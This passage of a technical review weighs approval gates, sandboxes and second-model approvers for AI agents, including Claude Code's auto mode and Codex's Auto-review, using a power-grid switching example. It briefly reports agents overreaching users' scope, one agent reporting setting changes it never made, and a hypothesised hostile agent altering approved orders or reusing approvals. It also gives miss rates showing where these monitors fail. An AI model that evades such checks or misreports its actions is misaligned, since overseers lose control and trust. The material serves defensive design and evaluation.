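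The inequality doesn't account for how well a model uses its input, and a short summary may be more useful than a long log. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, teams with a coordinator left out earlier facts less often than the baseline did (8.3% compared with 15.8% to 25.2%). A handover can therefore lose context or help an agent keep track of it.

In other 2026 papers, a single agent mostly cost less, but the results on quality were mixed. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* compared a single agent with a planner and executor that used the same model and tools. The pair had a modest benefit with weaker models, but with the stronger model the success rates were 78.7% for one agent and 78.8% for two, and one agent cost less. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, a single agent wrote reports about three times faster than a team of agents,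 at about half the cost. Practitioners preferred the single agent's report in one scenario and the team's in the other. On mathematics problems in *Beyond Division of Labor*, a team of three did better than a single agent with one model and worse with another.

### Dividing the work or dividing the permissions

None of these comparisons tests separation of duties. The agents in Kim and colleagues' teams all had the same tools, as did the planner and executor in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, so neither experiment required a second agent's consent before an agent acted. The results show the disadvantages of dividing work, which are among the disadvantages of dividing permissions. They can't show how many harmful actions dividing permissions would prevent.

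*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, one model can play every role in a team built on that model and produce the same conversations with the same probabilities. It can often do so with less computation, because it doesn't have to process shared text again for each role. When those conditions hold, naming one role "approver" adds no safety by itself.

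*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing divided permissions. In one scenario, a user got ordinary support and then demanded that the agent delete some accounts, claiming that a manager had approved it. Six models each ran ten times.

| Design | Behaved safely | Deletion tools out of reach |
|---|---|---|
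| One agent with every tool | 58% | no |
| Several agents, including an administrator | 95% | no |
| Several agents, with the administrator excluded | 100% | yes |
| One agent restricted to support tools | 100% | yes |

Using several agents made the models behave better, but only an enforced limit prevented access to the deletion tools, and it worked equally well with one agent. Stettler and colleagues sell the product behind the last design, and they tested a simulation of it. Their agent can also keep the tools from its first role when it adds a second, so one agent could hold both the planner's and the approver's permissions if a session allowed both roles.

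Strict division of duties also limits the context agents can use. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that if a planner must finish before the system reads untrusted material, it can't use anything the executor discovers later unless the design allows some feedback. STRATUS's read-only diagnosis agent can read untrusted logs, but its conclusions still go to an agent that can make changes.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that using several agents is easiest to justify when they really differ, for instance in their permissions, models, sensors or owners. Jing's system divides permissions, and Jing treats the drawbacks of doing so as something to test by experiment.

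Having a single record is a weaker argument for using one integrated agent. With several agents, logs can be scattered and responsibility unclear, but the system they operate can keep one log of every command it receives. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) recorded all tool calls this way in *SRE-Marathon*. Such a log also doesn't rely on any agent's account of its own actions.

### A time budget for approvals

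Tian and colleagues' benchmark is useful for estimating the harm done by waiting for approval, because its faults last only 4 to 12 minutes and often overlap. The best of ten methods combined fixed rules for grouping alerts with one model call per round. In its better run, it took a median of 188 seconds to detect a fault and 476 seconds to complete a repair. It repaired under 2% of faults in time, so the median repair time is based on very few cases.

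For a 12-minute fault, a repair at 476 seconds leaves 244 seconds to spare. Suppose a rule-based gate takes at most a second, another model takes 15 seconds, and a person takes four minutes. The model's time is about that of the slower planners in Grid-Agent, and the person's is roughly the gap between automatic and operator-validated switching in the U.S. Department of Energy's grid data.

| Approver | One approval | Three attempts, each approved |
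|---|---|---|
| Rule-based gate | under 1 s | under 3 s |
| Second model | 15 s | 45 s |
| Person | 240 s | 720 s |

A person could approve one repair with four seconds left, if the first repair was right and the approver did not block it by mistake. If the fault lasted eight minutes, the second model would also be too slow. With a four-minute fault, detection alone would use most of the time, so the repair would be too late even without the approver.

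An agent's own mistakes can delay a repair as long as an approval would. In one of Tian and colleagues' runs, Claude Code identified the failing service but then tried two useless changes to its settings and a patch that the benchmark's rules rejected. It rolled back to the previous release only two minutes before the fault ended, too late for the repair to take effect. An approver that recognised the changes as useless might have saved time.

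The number of approvals matters as much as the length of each one. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 cloud repairs, agents took 68 steps on average. A 15-second check on every step would add 17 minutes. Most of this delay is avoidable, because 60% to 72% of the tool calls that Clark and colleagues recorded only read the system. An approver could also judge a whole plan at once.

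Even that is too slow if a person has to approve every attempt. STRATUS retried at least five times in over 30% of the AIOpsLab problems. At four minutes per approval, a first attempt and five retries would add 24 minutes, so a company that wants an agent to try, undo and retry has to approve some actions in advance.

### Approving reversible actions in advance

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions beforehand by whether a later action can compensate for them, and requiring explicit authorization for those that can't be compensated. *Task-State Governance* (2026) draws similar lines. A cancellation message can make up for a mistaken notice, for example, but nothing restores a deleted account archive. A company might apply the idea like this:

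| Action | Can it be reversed? | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a failed program | Mostly, though unfinished work may be lost | In advance, up to a set number per hour |
| Return to the previous release | Yes, unless the new one changed the database's structure | In advance, for tested releases |
| Add servers | Yes, but the money is spent | In advance, up to a spending limit |
| Delete customer data | No | A person, every time |
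| Close a tie switch | The switch can reopen, but an injury is permanent | In advance only if a gate finds no crew in the clearance record |

Approval in advance still separates duties if someone other than the agent writes the list of allowed actions and a rule-based gate enforces it. The agent then decides when to act, but not which kinds of action are allowed.

The person who writes the list also needs to know that the reversal will work. *POLAR* (2026) criticises STRATUS for building its undo sequence from recorded commands, because nobody can examine the sequence until those commands have run. Reversal gets harder if several agents make changes at once, since undoing one agent's work may disturb another's. STRATUS avoids this by letting only one agent write at a time.

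The record can also be wrong. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, describes a payment provider that charges a customer just before the connection drops. The agent sees only an error. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it undoes only the steps it knows succeeded, the charge remains. Before doing either, it should check with the provider whether the payment went through.

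## A planner, a rule-based gate, an executor and an auditor tested together

Advance approval depends on a rule-based gate to enforce it. Jing put such a gate between a planner and an executor, added an auditor, and measured how many harmful actions got through with different sets of safeguards.

### From request to execution

The planner can submit an action as ordinary command text, like the lines an engineer enters in a terminal, or as a typed request. A typed request is a record with fixed fields, in which the operation must come from a short list and every file must have its full path. A gate that reads command text has to recognise every way of writing the same deletion, while in a typed request the word "delete" always appears in the same field. A typed switching request would also leave the planner no room to argue for the action.

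The gate applies 17 rules and returns "allow", "refuse" or "ask". An "ask" goes to a person, and the system refuses the action if nobody answers in time. The executor rechecks the approval before running anything. Each decision and its result go into a log. The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the log.

Jing assumes that the agent is hostile or that an attacker controls it. The agent may send any request, alter a file after the gate has approved it, or reuse an old approval.

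### One approval for one exact action

Suppose the planner writes order 41 to close a tie switch where nobody is working, and the gate approves it. Before the executor reads the order, the planner changes it to name the tie switch beside the repair crew. If the approval identifies the order only by its number, the executor will treat the changed order as approved and energize the crew's line.

To prevent this, the gate computes the order's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the order. The approval includes this hash. The executor computes the hash again from the order it is about to run, and refuses to run it if the two hashes differ.

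Jing's first version computed the hash from the description of the request instead of the file that would run. In a test with seven altered files, two ran and deleted a decoy. None ran after the correction. Across the 31 benchmark cases that attacked approvals, the executor's check of the file raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

Banks already follow a similar rule. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the UK's payment rules, requires a customer's approval code to be specific to the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code.

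Each approval should work only once, because an order that was safe when approved can be lethal later, even if its content still matches. Suppose that at eight o'clock, before the crew arrives, the gate approves closing the south tie. The executor closes it, and later someone reopens it. At two o'clock the crew is at work, but the order still has the same hash, so a reusable approval would let the executor close the tie again. Jing's system at first blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, but blocked all of them after approvals became single-use. The executor itself records the use, so a failure in later bookkeeping can't make the approval valid again.

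That doesn't address an approval issued at eight and first used at two, when the state of the task may have changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EffectMatch that also ties each approval to the current state of the task. If a company approves an invoice and then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer works. EffectMatch marks an approval as used before the action starts, so the agent can't use it to repeat the action. If a crash leaves the action undone, someone has to approve it again.

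EffectMatch also checks what the action did. Let $A$ be the changes that someone approved and $E$ the changes that the action made. The system accepts the result only if it can establish all of $E$ and

$$E = A$$

For example, marking an invoice as paid might trigger a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch would then reverse both changes. In tests on 206 business tasks, it let every clean run finish and stopped every incorrect change. This works because a database can hold a change back while a program inspects it. On a grid, closing a tie switch takes effect before any inspection, so the comparison could only stop whatever the agent planned to do next.

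### What each safeguard stopped

Jing's benchmark contains 313 cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 cases with a deliberate fault, such as a missing rule file. The actions were fixed in advance, so the experiment tested what happens after a planner makes a proposal, not how well an AI model plans.

The main results use 117 of the disguised attacks, because the other five could not have run on any version. The table shows five of the eight variants.

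| Variant | Harmful actions let through | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| Gate that reads command text | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| Four roles, with the executor's file check | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The gate alone stopped 64 attacks that direct execution let through. The full set of roles stopped 15 more, but this variant also added typed requests and other safeguards, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change. The file check made no difference because these attacks didn't alter anything after approval.

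The last large drop came from the sandbox, which stopped 27 of the remaining 36 attacks without any change to the division of roles. A gate has to recognise a harmful action from the request, whereas the sandbox limits where a program can write, however the agent words the request. Jing acknowledges that reporting only the final 7.7% would credit the four roles with stopping attacks that the sandbox stopped.

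The experiment doesn't show that the four roles are unnecessary, because no benchmark variant had the sandbox without them. The sandbox alone might have stopped many or few of the attacks that the gate stopped.

A sandbox works much like removing a permission and has the same limit. It could keep a grid agent from operating any switch outside its district, but not from operating the tie switch beside the crew. That switch would still need a gate that checks the clearance record.

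The sandbox did less against openly dangerous operations. The share let through fell from 29.7% (22 of 74 cases) to 23.0% (17 of 74). All these rates count "ask" as permission, assuming that an unattended agent might approve its own request. They therefore overstate the danger where a separate person answers and refuses.

### Checking the sandbox result

The 7.7% is a prediction from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing then ran 94 attacks in the real sandbox. Of these, 66 gave a usable result, and five (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates agree only by coincidence, because none of the five attacks that the model predicted would succeed was among the five that did. Of the five that succeeded, three deleted files inside the area where the agent was allowed to work, a fourth was unclear because of leftover files from the agent, and one was a genuine escape.

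A second test gives better evidence. Jing ran the same 88 attacks with the sandbox's protection on and off. Forty-five attacks got through only when it was off, and none got through only when it was on. The sandbox clearly helps, though its exact contribution to the full system is uncertain.

The sandbox also caused all the false stops, or legitimate tasks that the system blocked. The model first predicted 11, but five of these tasks only read files, which the real sandbox allows. The other six occurred mostly because the gate's rules allowed work in a temporary area that the sandbox did not. Aligning the two should remove some of them. With only 54 legitimate tasks, the true false-stop rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

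### Telling a model to seek approval

A simpler alternative to separating these duties is to instruct an agent to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. When Jing gave that instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra and had each judge 150 cases five times, the three models together allowed 78.1% of dangerous operations.

That figure makes the models look worse than they were because it also counts "ask" as permission. A model that followed the instruction and asked a person every time would score 100%. But the models did not always ask. GPT-6 Astra answered "execute" in 67.3% of its calls, although only a fifth of the cases were legitimate tasks. Even if it approved every legitimate task, it must also have approved at least 59% of the attacks, dangerous operations and broken cases without asking.

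The models were also inconsistent. Each model's five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. A rule-based gate gives the same answer whenever the request, rules and records are the same. It also uses no tokens, while the models cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

The models faced only 59 disguised attacks, too few for a precise comparison with the four-role system. The experiment also provides little evidence about using a separate model as an approver, because these models received only a general instruction to seek approval.

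### Faults that looked like caution

Testing exposed four defects in Jing's system that design reviews had missed. One programming error made two kinds of typed request fail every time. The system recorded each failure as a refusal, which made it look stricter and therefore safer. A utility that counted only refused switching orders could also mistake software errors for safety.

A logging defect also undermined the auditor. When two processes wrote to the log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight processes, 31.32% did. A lock that let only one process write at a time ended the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

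The system refused in only 87.5% of the cases where part of it was deliberately broken. That rate would be too low for a gate in front of live equipment, where a missing rule file should always stop the command.

Jing built both the system and its benchmark alone, and used the benchmark to find and fix defects. The final scores may therefore overstate how well the system handles new attacks. All the tests ran on one Windows computer, and none covered collusion between agents.

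### Certificates for cloud changes

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, apply a similar division to cloud infrastructure. The agent has no credentials for changing anything. It submits a proposal, which a program turns into a contract that names the target, the conditions before and after the change, and a way to reverse it. Another program scores the risk:

$$R = \alpha B + \beta P + \gamma D + \delta I + \eta U$$

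Here $B$ is how much the change could affect, $P$ the extra privileges it needs, $D$ the sensitivity of the data, $I$ how hard the change is to reverse, and $U$ the uncertainty. The Greek letters are weights. A simple restart needs only a check against fixed rules. Returning to an earlier release also needs several automated validators to agree, and a firewall change needs both of these checks and human signatures. The agent may never delete audit logs.

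If the proposal passes, the agent's request receives a signed certificate tied to the contract, the evidence behind it, the version of the rules and a time window. A separate executor checks all of these just before it acts. It also compares the live system with the evidence and refuses to act if they differ too much. On a grid, this would protect a crew that started work after the approval, provided the clearance record was part of the evidence.

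He and Yu concede that the score can be too low when a dependency is hidden. A program with no information about the crew might rate closing a tie as a small, reversible change. Their list also lacks a check that a certificate is used only once. The time window and the comparison with the live system would stop many repeats, but if someone reopened the tie within the window, the system might look the same as it did at approval, and the certificate might work again.

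He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 contracts that three engineers had labelled, running each five times. The prototype assigned the expected level of approval 96.8% of the time, with an unsafe admission rate of 0.4%. Approval took a median of 1.84 milliseconds with rules alone and 185 milliseconds with three validators. The tests ran on one workstation, with simulated changes to the cloud. The 0.4% can't be compared with Jing's 7.7% because He and Yu don't report how many contracts were dangerous, and a set with few dangerous contracts would produce a low rate even with a weak check.

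### Separate agents for writing and running

*L3M* borrows its rule from computer memory, where an operating system can prevent a program from both writing to a page of memory and running code from it. In one arrangement, a builder agent can write and compile a program but not run it. That is left to a runner agent, which cannot change the program. The agent that created the builder and the runner tells the runner which program is approved by giving its hash. Compiling can also run code, so the builder still needs a sandbox.

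*L3M* makes the builder and runner optional. A person's approval of a set of build instructions lasts until someone edits the instructions, unlike an approval in Jing's system. This is convenient for software that engineers build many times a day but would be dangerous for a switching order.

| | Jing | He and Yu | *L3M* build instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | The exact file | The contract, evidence, rule version and time window | The exact files |
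| Can the agent use it again? | No | No explicit check prevents it | Yes, until someone edits the files |
| Does the executor compare live conditions with those at approval? | No such check described | Yes | No |

The evidence for *L3M* includes mathematical proofs about individual checks, for instance that an agent's permissions at creation never exceed its parent's. The proofs don't establish that the whole system is safe. On 37 computer tasks with up to three attempts each, L3M solved 41.7% with general command access and 27.0% when limited to tools whose effects it could undo or had bounded in advance. Claude Code, with its permission checks off, solved 59.5%. The tool restrictions lowered L3M's score by 14.7 percentage points, while the gap to Claude Code also reflects that nobody had tuned L3M for such tasks. The tests included no attacks and did not compare the builder and runner with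 a single agent that does both jobs.

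## Claude Code and Codex: a second model that approves actions

Jing's models had to decide for themselves when to seek approval. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, take that decision away from the working agent. The program that runs the agent's commands sends the riskier ones to a second model, which allows or refuses them before they run. The coding agent is the planner, the second model is the approver, and the program is the executor.

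### Approval fatigue

Both products originally sent these requests to the user. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't prove that users are careless or that they trust the agent. Most of the commands were probably safe, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues from interviews with practitioners that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver.

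Other evidence suggests that many users have stopped checking. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with nearly all prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved some kinds of action without a close look.

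### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and has since made it the default for interactive sessions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes what happens to each action:

1. The program applies any fixed rules that the user or employer has written. Auto mode suspends rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
2. The agent can read files and edit most files in its project folder without review.
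3. Nearly everything else goes to the approver, including most commands and connections to other computers.

The approver works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it approves the action, the program runs the action. Otherwise, the approver reviews the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

By default, the approver blocks releases to production, database migrations and changes to shared infrastructure. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. A general remark such as "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize a mass deletion. An approval normally covers one action.

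After a refusal, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user again. If nobody is there to ask, the refused action doesn't run, but the agent continues with other work. The program also blocks an action if the approver doesn't return a verdict.

When the agent delegates a task to a helper agent, the approver checks the task before the helper starts. The helper receives the agent's instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so everything it then does looks authorized. This makes an unauthorized task harder to catch once the helper is running.

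### Why the approver doesn't read the agent's reasons

The approver receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. Claude Code withholds the agent's text and tool results from the approver.

Anthropic removes the agent's text because an agent could write a persuasive but false justification, such as that the user had already agreed. It removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. In its tests, including both made the approver worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages along with the agent's text and tool results produced the fewest misses, but the approver then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

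An agent's account can be wrong even when the agent isn't trying to persuade anyone. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent controlling real industrial equipment that reported five setting changes over more than three hours in which it issued no commands. A separate safety layer checked the commands themselves and refused 25 of the 61 that reached it over 14 runs.

The disadvantage of withholding tool results from the approver is lost context. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the approver can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, using a range of models as approvers. Even when the request stated exactly which jobs the agent could cancel, the approvers missed 60% of the forbidden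 cancellations without tool results, compared with 4% when they could read them.

Claude Code separately gives the approver a few of the missing facts. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to code, the program itself checks whether there are any and sends the result to the approver.

### How Codex's Auto-review works

Codex relies first on a sandbox. The agent acts without review inside the sandbox and asks for approval before going beyond it, for example to reach a blocked website or write to another folder. These requests go to the user by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends them to a separate reviewer agent instead.

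*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, and most edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox permits |
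| Does the approver receive the agent's explanations? | No | Its visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning |
| Does the approver receive tool results? | No, apart from facts the program adds | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Can the approver look things up? | No | Yes, by read-only checks, though it rarely does |
| What happens after repeated refusals | The program asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The program stops the agent's current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

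After a single refusal, Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer method or ask the user. The user can approve one refused action for one retry, and the reviewer then judges it again, taking that approval into account.

OpenAI uses Auto-review internally alongside the sandbox, fixed rules for particular commands, limits on network destinations and logs of the agents' actions, so it doesn't depend on the reviewer alone (OpenAI, 2026).

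### Anthropic's March figures and two independent tests

Anthropic published three tests when it launched auto mode.

| Test | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False stops on real actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real cases of overreach | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false stops but more than doubled the misses. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. With a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. This sample wasn't random, because Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, which leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

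In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), has since tested this weakness by giving Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope or the level of risk unclear. The system let through 81% of the forbidden changes overall, and 70.3% of those the approver reviewed. The approver also blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions it reviewed. Ji and colleagues caution that these tasks are unlike ordinary work, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's.

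In November, Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions. Claude Code's approver missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%) and Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%). These rates don't show which approver is better, because each judged only its own agent's actions.

In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say that colleagues' files were off limits. Across the three products that Yang and colleagues tested, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. A person who didn't know the rules might have approved those actions too.

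When Yang and colleagues wrote the limits into the requests, misses on the recorded actions fell to 8% for Claude Code and 20–26% for Codex. When the agents repeated the tasks with these limits, they proposed no forbidden actions. Using a stronger model as approver didn't reliably reduce misses, so a company should write down what its agents may touch before it pays for a better approver. But Yang and colleagues took their limits from the benchmark's answers, and a company's own list would have gaps.

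### People and a model judging the same commands

For its August report, Anthropic compared its approver with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded the tester's decision, and the dangerous command never ran.

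| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the model to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed level. Part of the testers' decline may reflect a change in who was being tested, if only people who worked quickly reached the later prompts.

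The testers were probably less careful than people are at work, because they had no codebase of their own to lose and knew they were in a study. Each saw only one dangerous command, which Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, so we can learn little about borderline cases from the comparison. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands either side blocked, and it sells the product that did better. The result is still good evidence against relying on people to approve a long series of routine prompts, but checking one switching order against the network diagram, as an engineer does, is a different task.

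Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work people did in each.

### What a 99% approval rate can show

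OpenAI reports that the agent stops to ask the user about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user after three. The user therefore answers three requests instead of 720.

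An approval rate of 99% shows that the reviewer seldom gets in the way. It can't show that the approved requests were safe, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Two imaginary reviewers could each receive 1,000 requests and approve exactly the same share:

| | Accurate reviewer | Lax reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests received | 9 | 50 |
| Harmful requests refused | 9 | 5 |
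| Legitimate requests refused | 0 | 4 |
| Approval rate | 99.1% | 99.1% |

OpenAI found that its reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had already approved. This figure measures agreement with users, so it is weak evidence of safety if the users were approving requests without checking them.

The results on deliberately harmful cases are more informative. Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to steal secrets, upload data or run hostile code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't a security guarantee and isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions.

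Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 720 attempted attacks that used planted instructions. Against Codex, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Auto-review mode also keeps the sandbox, so the drop can't all be attributed to the reviewer. Against Claude Code, 0.09% succeeded with its checks off and none in auto mode. Nearly all of Claude's resistance therefore came from the working agent, and the approver had few attacks left to stop. Willison (2026), an independent commentator on AI security, wants more outside confirmation of the Claude result. OpenAI has released a newer Auto-review since the test.

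### What an approver should see

Better information also helps human reviewers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about agents' requests. In one example, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had earlier filled with raw invoices. The request looked harmless unless the reviewer knew where the file's contents came from.

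| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging those facts may have helped further, but the adjusted difference could be zero. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

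A model benefits from seeing consequences too, because the same clean-up command might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. *"Shall We Approve?"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that first runs each command in a sandboxed copy and gives the approver a short report of what changed. If the approver refuses, the system restores the earlier state. On tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool did hidden damage, this reduced harmful outcomes in Claude Code from 62.7% to 6.9% without changing the agent or the approver model.

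In the researchers' own system, the report cut the share of harmless versions of these tasks that the approver blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%. Asking a model to predict the effects instead reduced harm about as much as the report did, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

### A switching order in place of a software command

None of these tests involved a plant or a power grid, where the same error rates would have different consequences. If a grid agent proposed 10,000 switching actions and only one was dangerous, an approver with Anthropic's March error rates would refuse about 40 legitimate actions and have an 83% chance of refusing the dangerous one. Only about one refusal in 50 would be justified, so control-room staff might learn to override refusals, just as programmers learned to click "approve".

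An approver is also hard to test when dangerous actions are rare. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of them, engineers would need to test it on about 300 dangerous actions with no misses. If one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, collecting that many from real operation would take three million proposals. Engineers would have to invent most of the cases, as OpenAI did, and invented cases may not include the accident that eventually happens.

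Coding tools can tolerate some misses because users can often restore files. Claude Code lets the agent edit project files without review partly for that reason. Wu and colleagues' method likewise depends on keeping a command's effects inside the sandbox, because the system can't undo effects that have left it. On a grid, a simulation would have to replace the trial run, so the approver would see predicted effects rather than observed ones.

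The approver would also need to assess a command's effect on the plant, because a correctly written command can still overload a line (*TwinGridShield*, 2026). Relying on the same data as the planner would be another weakness, as it was for Grid-Agent's validator. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) corrupted measurements shared by the planner and a simulator-based approver in a simulated distribution grid. The approver allowed 95% of unsafe requests, compared with 3.1% when it also used independent meter readings.

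A model that runs in a vendor's cloud may not have access to such data. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, report that site policies restrict sending engineering and operating data outside the plant. They therefore ran their assistant's model on site at two gas power plants, with limited computing power.

In the repair crew example, auto mode's approver would receive the instruction to relieve the north feeder and the command to close the tie. The command is consistent with the instruction, but the approver wouldn't see the crew's clearance record because Claude Code removes tool results. Codex's reviewer might see the record if the planner had read it, or might look it up. A utility could adapt Claude Code's check for unsaved changes by having a program fetch the clearance record and attach it to every switching request.

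Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which casts doubt on that advice unless the reviewer has few decisions to make and enough information for each. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those plan rejections surely reflect taste, but they suggest that people do read plans. A utility that wants a person's judgement should therefore ask for it once, on the whole switching order, before switching begins.

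## Whether a second model catches the first one's errors

An approver can't catch a planner's mistake if it makes the same mistake. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so an approver may accept a harmful action for the same reason that the planner proposed it. To judge how much protection an approver gives, a designer needs to know how often both models are wrong about the same action, as well as how accurate the approver is.

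### How shared errors limit an approver

Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A second pump helps if the first wears out, but a flood can disable both. Engineers often use the beta-factor model, which attributes a fixed share of each part's failures to causes that disable every copy at once and treats the rest as independent. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to groups of language models.

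For an approver, let $b$ be the share of the planner's harmful actions that the approver is bound to accept because it makes the same mistake. Let $q$ be its miss rate on the rest. Then

$$\text{miss rate} = b + (1-b)q$$

This has the same form as the formula for a human checker in a nuclear plant. Suppose a planner proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

| Approval | Harmful actions allowed, out of 100 |
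|---|---|
| One approver, $b = 0$, $q = 0.1$ | 10 |
| One approver, $b = 0.3$, $q = 0.1$ | 37 |
| Two such approvers with the same blind spots | about 31 |
| One approver, $b = 0.3$, $q$ halved to 0.05 | about 34 |
| One approver, $b$ halved to 0.15, $q = 0.1$ | about 24 |

With $b = 0.3$, at least 30 harmful actions get through, no matter how many approvers with the same blind spots the company adds. An approver with a 1% false-stop rate also blocks about 1,000 good actions. If a second approver's false stops fall on different actions, adding it blocks almost 1,000 more good actions and stops about six more harmful ones.

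A company can estimate $b$ for its own pair of models. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends collecting the planner's actual errors and having the approver judge each one several times. Another check may catch an error if the approver's verdict on it varies, but more checks by that approver won't help with errors it accepts every time. Errors from another model can't be used for this estimate because $b$ depends on the particular pair.

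### Wrong answers in common

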